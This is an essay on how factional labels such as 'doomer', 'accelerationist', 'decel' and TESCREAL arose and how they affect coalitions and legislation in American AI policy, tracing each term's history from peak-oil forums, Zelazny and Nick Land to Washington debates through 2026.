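# How labels such as "doomer", "accelerationist" and TESCREAL affect coalitions in AI policy

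## The factions in AI policy and what a label does

People who argue over artificial intelligence (AI) policy label one another. Opponents call those who think advanced AI may well end in catastrophe "doomers". Those who want AI built fast and with few restraints are called "accelerationists", and some use the name themselves. Critics of a cluster of futurist philosophies call it by the acronym TESCREAL. These labels could affect legislation by dividing or uniting lawmakers and outside groups whose combined support would pass or defeat a bill. But money, interests and party might have produced the same outcomes without them.

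The campaign to stop American states from regulating AI shows the tone of the debate. After two attempts in Congress had failed, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling his administration to sue states over their AI laws. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* reports that Steve Bannon, a leading voice of Trump's populist base, blamed "tech bros" who he said were lining their pockets. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, and Trump attributed their warnings to "a lot of negative forces". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) noted that it was unclear whom he meant.

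### Labels, frames and party names

"Tech bros" at least identifies a set of people and suggests what they want, whereas "negative forces" could mean anybody. That makes "tech bros" a movement label, a short name for a group of people and their presumed beliefs, whether the group chose the name or others imposed it. A frame, by contrast, is a way of describing an issue that stresses some considerations over others. "We must beat China" is a frame, and Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington uses it, for contradictory ends. Advocates of AI safety rules say regulation builds trust, which speeds adoption and so beats China, while the industry's allies say that leaving companies alone beats China. Because all sides talk this way, Justen does not count "China hawks" as a camp.

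"AI safety" is a troublesome term because it names both a goal and a fairly specific group of people. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each speaker defines differently. In *The AI Factions*, a field guide to AI politics, Gage found four meanings in use by September 2026. People who fear extinction mean preventing it, researchers on bias mean preventing discrimination, and conservatives in Trump's MAGA movement mean protecting children. Technology investors hear regulatory capture, or rules shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Two senators can therefore both favor "AI safety" without agreeing on any policy.

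TESCREAL is a label because it names people, unlike an acronym such as NDAA, which names a bill, the annual defense authorization act. Labels also differ from party names. A party has candidates, officers and registered voters, so somebody can say who belongs to it. There is no membership list of doomers, so a speaker can apply the word to anyone from a researcher who wants the whole field shut down to one who would like a bigger budget for safety research.

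Some groups choose their own labels, and others get them from opponents. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, chose theirs. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult that accelerationists use for people who want to slow AI development. "Doomer" is also mostly imposed by opponents, but some people have adopted it, including a commenter on the web forum LessWrong who claimed in 2023 to be "a little bit doomer and a little bit accelerationist". A senator who calls himself an accelerationist gives listeners some evidence of how he is likely to vote, but the same word from an opponent mainly shows what the opponent thinks of him.

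It is hard to find a name for a faction that nobody objects to. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong post from summer 2023, proposes "realist" and "pragmatist" as the least bad options for a short, inoffensive name for people more troubled by AI's present harms than by its distant ones. One reader objected that both words prejudge the argument in that group's favor and suggested "mundane-ist", while admitting that it is not a word.

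### Where the names come up

In American politics, people use these labels mostly in arguments over frontier models, state laws and data centers. Basu describes widely differing proposals for frontier models, the most powerful AI systems at a given time. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, want to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, want companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has told the companies that they can slow themselves down if they think the pace is too fast. Basu writes that Trump's "accelerationist allies" suspect the companies of wanting rules that would lock in their lead.

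Republicans are divided over preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the December 2025 order made clear where each party's factions stood on AI.

Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, draw people into AI policy debates who may have no view on superintelligence. In a survey by the Annenberg center that Gage cites, 61% of voters opposed having one near their home and 14% were in favor. Their objections concern electricity bills and land. "Doomer" describes such people badly, and local campaigns have made up other names. Annie Andrews, who won a Senate race in South Carolina in 2026, called her opponent Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". Congress has offered them little. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure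 with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs.

### Six factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the edition of the field guide published on November 6, just after the midterm elections, gives the fullest account of who is arguing over AI policy. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which describes its work as helping progressive organizations use new technology. Higher Ground Labs, a progressive venture fund, launched the institute with the Cooperative Impact Lab, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Progressive Incubator Looks to 'De-Risk' New Tech for Campaigns*. Gage's biography on an *our team* page lists eight years in the Obama administration. The guide is best read as an account from the left, written for the left.

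Gage's Tech Right consists of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and their allies around Trump. They believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects big incumbents and helps China, and that one national law should replace fifty state laws. Justen adds that they inherited from e/acc the concern that every delay means deaths that faster AI development might have prevented.

The AI Safety faction believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading companies therefore need binding rules now, and that both parties must take up the issue. Much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which by Justen's account has put more than $530 million into the cause since 2016. The faction's members disagree about Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky,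 an early theorist of AI risk, and his allies want AI development shut down and consider Anthropic hypocritical, while others think its caution might set the standard for other companies.

The AI Ethics faction holds that AI already does harm through biased systems, badly paid data work and surveillance. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) blame the systems themselves, the companies behind them and governments beholden to those companies, so they reject "responsible use" as an untenable middle ground. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe AI Ethics and AI Safety as overlapping communities. The two communities' differences became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the strongest models. Some of the sharpest criticism came from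 researchers who thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks at the expense of existing ones.

AI Populists are on the left and focus on who has power. According to Gage, they think most people are open to AI as a technology but hostile to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that now come with it. They see surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as real harms, and also use them to start a larger argument about wealth. Some want a moratorium on data centers, but others think that is the wrong goal.

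MAGA Populists worry about displaced American workers, vast power in the hands of a tiny elite, and harm to children and communities, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Senator Josh Hawley is the best-known of them in Congress. Their proposals include limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data center construction. Their influence with the president is disputed. The group Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but a source told Axios for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House.

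Gage describes the remaining faction, the Pragmatists, by what they do: they shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. Many of them could probably agree with the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), in which Daniel Castro hopes for a coalition of "pragmatic" members of both parties who would strengthen American leadership, speed adoption and see that people get tangible benefits. He contrasts this coalition with an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans. The 2023 LessWrong post used the word differently, counting Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the AI industry and co-inventor of "TESCREAL", among the "pragmatists".

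Justen's map is a useful check on how much Gage's depends on who drew it, because Justen works at a journalism center that Coefficient Giving funds and so is closer to the safety camp. Both maps include the Tech Right, the safety camp, the ethics camp and the MAGA base, but they differ on the left. Justen has no AI Populists and puts the left-wing opposition in the ethics camp, which he calls "Bluesky AI" after the social network, a name its members did not choose. The left populists are therefore the least settled group on Gage's list, and also the one closest to the progressive organizations her institute serves.

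Broader categories leave out more detail. The tracker Gage uses for her campaign finance figures divides political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" category includes both a network that Anthropic funds and one whose stated goal is to make AI money politically toxic, and the two might not support the same bill.

### Two against one

The LessWrong post made a simpler but still useful argument, that the debate confuses outsiders because it has three sides, whereas abortion and gun control have two for most people. Doomers worry most that AI will end the world. Realists worry most about what powerful people will do with it. Some realists, like Gebru, are thinking of technology companies, and others, like Klon Kitchen, are thinking of China. Boosters worry that fear and overregulation will deprive humanity of AI's benefits. On almost any important question, two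 of these groups line up against the third.

| Question, as of 2023 | On one side | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI threaten human existence? | Doomers | Realists and boosters |
| Is too little regulation the greater danger? | Doomers and realists | Boosters |
| Is something like human-level AI likely within five years? | Doomers and boosters | Realists |

The post's example was the Munk Debate, a public debate held in Toronto that summer on whether AI poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does. Their opponents, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, made arguments that the poster at first could not reconcile. LeCun thought the dangers were engineering problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term, and worried about jobs and disinformation.

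If this is right, an alliance lasts only as long as the question it formed around, and a label does more harm on some questions than on others. Names that set doomers and realists against each other would do no harm in an argument about extinction, where the two disagree anyway, but would do a lot of harm in a vote on regulation, where on this account they belong together. Gage writes that the fight over TESCREAL has left "open wounds" between the safety and ethics camps, which match the doomers and realists almost exactly. The poster expected cooperation between the two to be hard and perhaps not to happen at all.

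Readers of the post raised fair objections. Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power, so he belongs in two corners. The heads of the largest AI companies take the extinction risk seriously but build the technology anyway, so they fit in none. The poster conceded that it would be safer to sort positions than people. The corners also depend on who defines them. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) counted "at least three extremes", much like the post's. But *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, has doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who talk of national security and competition with China. The essay openly sides with the reformers, and the people it calls doomsayers would not choose that name.

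Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute the axis from doomer to accelerationist. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* places people on two scales instead: how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation, habit and slow organizations, that stand between a capable model and any effect. People who score high on the first and low on the second expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They include many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe, so a doomer and an accelerationist can fall in the same quadrant. In the opposite quadrant are people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

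Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves high on both. In their medical example, a determinist says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and his colleagues think the skeptic is right but should go on to ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they want most effort to go into society's resilience. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, had already rejected both the utopian and the dystopian picture. Justen did not count its followers as a tribe, on the grounds that nobody was holding conferences or lobbying for the idea. "Normal technology" has so far been a way to frame AI and not a label for a group, but that may change now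 that its authors have founded a research organization, STABL.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it stops

To pass a federal law, any of these factions must get past a series of people who can block it. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills get no further. The rest need time on the floor, which the majority's leaders control in each chamber. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A faction can avoid some of these steps by attaching its proposal to a bill that Congress is bound to pass, such as the defense authorization act, or to a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

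AI bills in Congress have tended to stall before a floor vote. In September 2026, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Having sponsors from both parties had not been enough to get one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills in the Senate, from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley, none with a timetable. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported both a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate to override him, more than either party has on its own.

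## Where "doomer", "accelerationist" and "decel" came from

Most of the labels that the two sides of these bills use for each other are older than the bills. "Doomer" developed on internet forums about oil. "Accelerationist" came from a science fiction novel and was then taken up in left-wing theory. Both words acquired meanings in the process that make them odd names for the people they are now applied to.

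### Doomers before AI

Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American words, found that "doomer" was rare before 2005. That year it caught on among people worried about peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. On February 23, 2005, a poster on one of their message boards sorted its best-known contributors into optimists, moderates and doomers. All of them expected trouble, but a doomer, the poster explained, thought "its all over for the human race".

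"Doomer" soon also meant someone who had given up. A month later, another poster objected when a fellow member called himself a doomer, because doomers "slink into their holes" and this man had written a book and hundreds of posts. The poster called him "a fighter, not a doomer". *CONFESSIONS OF AN EX-DOOMER* (2006), a post on the blog Peak Oil Debunked by someone who had once accepted the name, urged readers worried about oil to keep thinking for themselves and not swallow "the dogma of PO doomerism".

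Toby Hemenway, a writer on sustainable farming, acknowledged in Resilience's *The origins of peak oil doomerism* (2006) that people in the movement disliked the label but that many of them had "an apocalyptic bent". He had learned this from the response to his prediction that peak oil would bring unemployment and hardship but no collapse. Hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naive optimist and a "cornucopian", the movement's insult for people who think resources will not run out.

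Kurt Cobb, writing on Resilience a year or so later, looked for a better name for the peak oil movement. "If we don't label ourselves, someone will do it for us," he warned. He rejected "peakist", which seemed to come from a hostile consultants' report, "peak oil advocate", because the movement wasn't advocating for oil to run out, and "believer", which sounded like a cult. He settled on "peak oil activist" until someone could suggest a better term. The AI safety camp later searched for a better name in much the same way, with less success.

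By the late 2010s, "doomer" had moved into arguments about climate change. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, wrote a paper arguing that it was too late to prevent a breakdown of civilization, and it had been downloaded more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called the paper's "doomist framing" a new kind of denial, arguing that people who believe nothing can help are as unlikely to act as people who deny the problem. The loudest critics of climate doomers were people who wanted more climate policy. Meanwhile, in September 2018, users of the anonymous forum 4chan had started drawing the Doomer as a young man in a dark beanie with a cigarette who no longer saw the point of trying. He was one of several cartoon characters whose names play on "boomer".

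An early use of the word in arguments about AI kept this sense of giving up. In April 2022 Yudkowsky told readers of LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (getting advanced AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and should aim to die with a little more dignity. A reader who was plainly also worried about AI objected that this attitude would push people toward "ineffective doomerism", using the word to criticize a loss of nerve among people on the same side.

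A year later, "doomer" meant nearly the opposite. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In April Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, responded to both in Techdirt with *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. She used "doomer" for overly energetic campaigners who invent scenarios without evidence, want AI stopped and ask frightened people for money. She listed six criteria and took a seventh, that doomers ignore trade-offs, from the policy analyst Adam Thierer. By her definition, a doomer must meet all seven. She also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who found "AI doomism" hard to tell from an apocalyptic religion.

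Nobody could accept that definition of himself, since it includes making things up. It is also hard to apply. On April 2, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized hype about AI, had asked whether he was a doomer if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy. Weiss-Blatt decided that he was not. Somebody else had told him that he was one for as long as he avoided the conversation and appealed to "populist fearmongering". Marcus had signed the pause letter. He agreed with the people Weiss-Blatt was attacking about policy but not about the forecast, and the label "doomer" doesn't distinguish between the two.

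Weiss-Blatt has since used the word more freely. She lists Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks (who runs the Center for AI Safety) and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo among the "AI doomer figures" interviewed in a documentary by Daniel Roher.

### From Zelazny to Nick Land

In Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light* (1967), a small elite on a colonized planet keeps advanced technology to itself and rules everyone else as gods. Rebels called Accelerationists want to give the technology to the people.

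Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist at the University of Chichester in England, brought the word "accelerationism" into political theory. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, reports that he named it "in a critical vein" in a 2010 book. He meant the belief that the way out of capitalism is to go further into it, and faster. According to Monoskop, an online archive of art and theory, Noys traced the belief to three works of the early 1970s and spoke at a workshop on accelerationism in London in September 2010. "Accelerationist" was thus a critic's term before people used it as a boast. "Doomer" changed in the opposite direction, starting partly as a name that people used for themselves and becoming an insult.

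Nick Land, the thinker people now most associate with accelerationism, had done much of his work before Noys named it. He and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick, which was active from about 1993 to 2003. Shanahan and Singler (2024) describe the unit's mixture of technology, philosophy and the occult in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*. They write that Land saw capitalism and AI as nearly interchangeable, and they quote a scholar who calls him a traitor who sided with an inhuman intelligence "against his own kind". Land also promoted the idea of "hyperstition", a fiction that becomes true as people believe it and act on it.

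Some on the left embraced the word. *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (Williams and Srnicek, May 2013) called for the left to use modern technology to build a future beyond capitalism. Williams and Srnicek wrote that accelerationism pushes toward "an alternative modernity that neoliberalism is inherently unable to generate". Venture capitalists who call themselves accelerationists today share the label but would reject almost everything else in the manifesto.

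The far right uses "accelerationist" in yet another sense. Neo-Nazis who call themselves accelerationists want to bring about the collapse of society through violence, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 used the term in his manifesto. Many police officers and researchers of extremism know only this meaning. Noys has also worked on the far right's appropriation of technology and acceleration, according to his university's submission to REF 2021, Britain's national assessment of research.

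Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a blog post on the history of accelerationism, calls it a "promiscuous term" whose claims few people know, including many who identify with it. The word had already lost most of its politics by the time it reached Silicon Valley. When the news site CoinDesk introduced Noys (2020), *What Crypto Sees in Accelerationism*, it described the philosophy as the belief that technological progress "should be greatly sped up", without mentioning what would come after capitalism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) questioned whether the movement was still worth criticizing when so few accelerationists remained, though he mainly meant those on the left. A few weeks after his essay appeared, Trump signed the order against state AI laws that accelerationists in his administration had wanted.

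### e/acc, decel and d/acc

The accelerationists around Trump were influenced more by a social media account than by Land or Noys. In 2022 a Twitter user called "Beff Jezos" and a few friends, most also pseudonymous, began promoting effective accelerationism. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement to do the most good by evidence and reasoning, which is also a major funder of AI safety work. Shanahan and Singler write that contemporary accelerationists sometimes use the new name as a "counterpoint" to the altruists' concern with existential risk.

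The founders of e/acc wanted to speed up technology and markets. They wrote in their principles that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They thought intelligence would have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. Critics have quoted the line about allegiance ever since as proof that the movement does not mind if machines replace people.

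In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had started an AI hardware company, Extropic, at about the same time as the movement. Verdon confirmed this and said he had opened the account to spread hope and optimism, and to share thoughts he couldn't post under his own name because of the secrecy of his job. His critics soon pointed out that he also stood to gain from a faster build-out of AI.

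Marc Andreessen took these ideas to a much bigger audience. In June 2023, his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to make money from the rules. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October, he wrote "We believe in accelerationism" and argued that slowing AI would cost lives that AI could have saved, which he called a form of murder. The manifesto's list of patron saints includes Beff Jezos and Nick Land.

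"Decel" came out of the same circles. It is hard to date because it began in short posts, without a definition. It spread on Twitter during 2023, and accelerationists used it often that November, when they blamed people who wanted to slow AI for the OpenAI board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman. It rhymes with "incel", which is part of its appeal to those who use it, and hardly anyone applies it to themselves. Calling someone a decel assumes that the dispute is about speed. That fits Yudkowsky, who does want AI development to stop, but a researcher who wants hiring software tested for racial bias may have no opinion on how fast the field should move, and a family trying to keep a data center off the next field probably has none either.

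Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the label d/acc in November 2023 to try to keep the part of the accelerationist name he liked. The "d" could stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential, and the idea was that people should develop technologies that protect them faster than those that threaten them. He supported his case with nine Twitter polls, which asked whether people would prefer one group to get highly advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or everyone to wait ten years. Most respondents preferred the delay in all nine, whichever group he named, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the results suggested that some people who like technology object to a monopoly on it even more than to a delay.

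The case of d/acc suggests that a well-chosen name cannot build a coalition by itself. It combines accelerationism's enthusiasm with a response to the safety camp's worry, and one commentator thought at the time that it was already drawing anxious technologists away from the doomers. It has kept some followers among programmers, but it was not among the six factions of American AI politics that Gage mapped three years later.

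Choosing your own label doesn't make others like it, either. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, the essayist Peter Clarke writes that he would side with the accelerationists over the doomers every time, but thinks most people watching would take the other side, because accelerationists seem untroubled by the deaths and upheaval that even a good outcome would bring. He quotes Andreessen and Verdon reacting to a residency for people who wanted to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen called AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift", and Verdon accused doomers of running "psyop factories".

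### The words reach Washington

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". A month later, speaking to technology investors in Washington, he addressed the dispute between the "techno-optimists" and the populists on his own side and called himself a proud member of both tribes. He was using the labels to hold a coalition together. "Techno-optimist" was Andreessen's word, and the people it described liked it, so Vance could use it without offending his audience.

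David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, preferred hostile labels. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X in August 2025. He argued that no single model had pulled far ahead of its rivals by improving itself, and that several companies were competing closely. That argument is about forecasts, and opponents can answer it. In October he made a claim about motives, accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win rules that would favor it. Both "doomer" and the charge of regulatory capture let an official dismiss a proposed rule without discussing its text, but the first portrays the rule's supporters as deluded and the second portrays them as cynical. Andreessen had earlier called these two groups Baptists and bootleggers.

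Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already objected to the word "doomer". "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he told the Big Technology podcast in July 2025. He said his father had died of a disease that became far more curable a few years later, so he understood well the harm slow science can do. His company was also building some of the strongest models in the world at the time. Officials could still link him to the movement through other labels. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism".

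Reporters, meanwhile, now use "accelerationist" as an ordinary description. When Basu wrote about Trump's "accelerationist allies", the word described what those people want from AI policy and no longer implied any familiarity with Land or even Verdon.

It is unclear how common these labels are. Nobody seems to have published a count of "doomer", "decel" or "accelerationist" in the Congressional Record, or a careful one for news archives. People who think the labels have taken over the debate and people who think they are confined to a few hundred accounts on X are both relying on memorable examples. A count of the Record would show whether lawmakers use the labels on the floor of Congress, though not whether the labels changed any votes.

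### Should anyone say "doomer"?

Users of LessWrong, many of whom are doomers by most definitions, have argued about the word since at least 2023. One objection is that it is vague. Some people use it for anyone who thinks extinction from AI is likely enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. That includes the hundreds of researchers and executives, Altman and Amodei among them, who signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Others reserve it for people like Yudkowsky, who expect extinction unless the world changes course. In climate debates it usually means someone who thinks action is useless, a view very few people hold about AI.

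"Doomer" also merges a forecast with a policy. In 2024 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, proposed separate terms for the two. For the forecast, he suggested "AGI-wary" for people who put the chance of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence at roughly 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80%, and "AGI-grim" for anything higher. The separation makes sense, since someone who puts the risk at 5% might support a pause because the stakes are so high, and someone who puts it at 50% might oppose one because it would give the lead to a less careful developer. But few people outside these circles have heard of his terms.

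Another objection is that the label turns an opinion into an identity. One LessWrong moderator argued that beliefs about AI should change with the evidence, and that people find this harder once a belief defines a named tribe with an opposing tribe. The moderator suggested "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned", or simply describing what somebody thinks, however long that takes. Other users replied that "AI pessimist" would fit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender equally well, though both are scathing about predictions of extinction. Another argued that the label exists to let people ignore an argument, and that anybody who uses it should not be taken seriously.

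Those who defended the word mostly did so because they had no better one. One wrote that critics must be able to refer to a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on politics, and that he would rather be rude than inaccurate if those were the only choices. Another user pointed out that staff at Open Philanthropy and researchers in Berkeley used "doomer" among themselves without ill will. Someone else doubted that the word mattered, because the tribalism came from social media and would be about the same whatever words people used. Skeptics make the same claim about movement labels generally, and nobody in the discussion had evidence for or against it.

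Among critics, Landau-Taylor (2025) probably uses "doomer" with the most thought, in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for *Palladium* magazine. He apologizes for the rudeness and explains why he uses the word anyway. By his account, the people he means first called themselves advocates of AI safety. Then people with smaller worries took up the name, so they switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened again. Yudkowsky tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", which others didn't take over but few people adopted. That left "AI doomers" as the only name that outsiders understand.

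Landau-Taylor distinguishes the doomers from others who want to restrain AI, such as critics of algorithmic bias and the Hollywood unions. He says some doomers dismiss these groups as Luddites, while others favor "alliances of convenience". His main complaint is about the doomers' strategy. He argues that they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories by persuading clever people that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, and that they may now persuade the American government to build it for the military. If he is right about the history, few people have done more to accelerate AI than the doomers, and the two labels describe people's aims much better than their effects.

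Even so, his usage can mislead readers. He calls the doomers a coalition and lists Pause AI, which demands a pause in AI development, alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for much more modest rules. He does say that most of the coalition thinks a pause impractical, but a reader in a hurry will probably miss that and conclude that a senator who supports safety testing has joined a campaign to shut the field down.

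"Neoliberalism" has a similar history. In a 2009 article, the political scientists Taylor Boas and Jordan Gans-Morse examined 148 journal articles published between 1990 and 2004 that used the term. Authors often left it undefined, applied it to a very wide range of things and used it far more often to criticize than to praise. Hardly anyone claimed to be a neoliberal. German economists of the Freiburg School had earlier used the word approvingly for a moderate revision of classical liberalism. It became pejorative when critics in Latin America applied it to the economic program of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile.

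Boas and Gans-Morse asked why scholars often argue about the meaning of "democracy" but seldom about the meaning of "neoliberalism". They concluded that people on all sides want to claim the word "democracy", so they argue over what it means. When only critics of free markets use a word such as "neoliberalism", their opponents have no reason to dispute its definition, so the critics can use it loosely.

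"Doomer" fits this pattern only partly. Opponents do most of the naming, and they apply the label to very different people. But Weiss-Blatt and Landau-Taylor both defined whom they meant by it. People called doomers, including Marcus and Amodei, have also objected to the label, which a set of economic policies cannot do.

### The fight over "safety"

"AI safety" is more like "democracy", in that people dispute what the term covers. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just taken leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Their quarrel, which also produced the acronym TESCREAL, was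 partly about whose concerns should count as safety.

For a while governments seemed comfortable with the word "safety". Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and around the same time Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The word then disappeared from the summits' names. Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later.

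In Paris, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. They had in effect resolved the ambiguity of "safety" by keeping the risks that worry the safety camp and dropping those that worry the ethics camp. They may also have been thinking of Washington, though they did not say so.

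Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the American institute's name in June 2025, when he renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". His mention of censorship makes more sense given that AI companies' safety teams worked on bioweapons but also decided when a chatbot should refuse to write something offensive. Many conservatives knew "safety" mainly from the refusals. In July Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when asked for pictures of them.

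"Woke AI" is a label for machines, but it also let opponents of regulation associate engineers who worry about engineered viruses with campaigners against biased software. Neither group would have chosen the association. Landau-Taylor had complained that the campaigners borrowed the engineers' prestige. Lutnick's supporters tended to blame the engineers for the campaigners' habits.

The renamed offices carried on with much of their old work. The American center kept testing models for national security risks, and in the fall of 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than American ones. The British institute still tested how useful frontier models were to attackers. Officials in both countries evidently thought the word "safety" was enough of a liability to remove. It is less obvious that much changed for the scientists, apart from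 the name and a list of subjects, chiefly bias, that they were no longer to raise.

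## TESCREAL and the split between AI ethics and AI safety

TESCREAL names what its inventors think many "doomers" and "accelerationists" have in common, despite being on opposite sides of an argument. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and Timnit Gebru began using the acronym in 2023 while writing a paper together, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay in Truthdig, Torres wrote that the two coined it so they could discuss seven overlapping ideologies without constantly repeating seven long words.

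The TESCREAL label still matters for coalitions, because if the safety camp and the accelerationists belong to one movement, people who worry about biased software or badly paid data workers have little reason to ally with either.

### The seven ideologies

Supporters and critics of the acronym define its parts in much the same way. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide that agrees with the paper, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, who does not, give roughly these definitions:

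- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, for example by living indefinitely.
- Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism, organized in 1988, whose followers hoped that intelligence and order would expand without limit.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that AI will before long surpass human intelligence and set off changes too fast for people to follow.
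- Cosmism, in the modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, is the hope that humans will merge with machines, spread through space and remake the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around the forum LessWrong, which tries to train people to reason better and has long been preoccupied with AI.
- Effective altruism, which supplies two of the letters, is the charitable movement whose name e/acc plays on.
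- Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Brennan considers cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism and points out that without it the letters would spell REALEST.

### Gebru and Torres's argument

Gebru and Torres first link the movements through their founders. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in 2003 he wrote the paper from which longtermism grew. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009. For these two men, the biographical link is hard to dispute.

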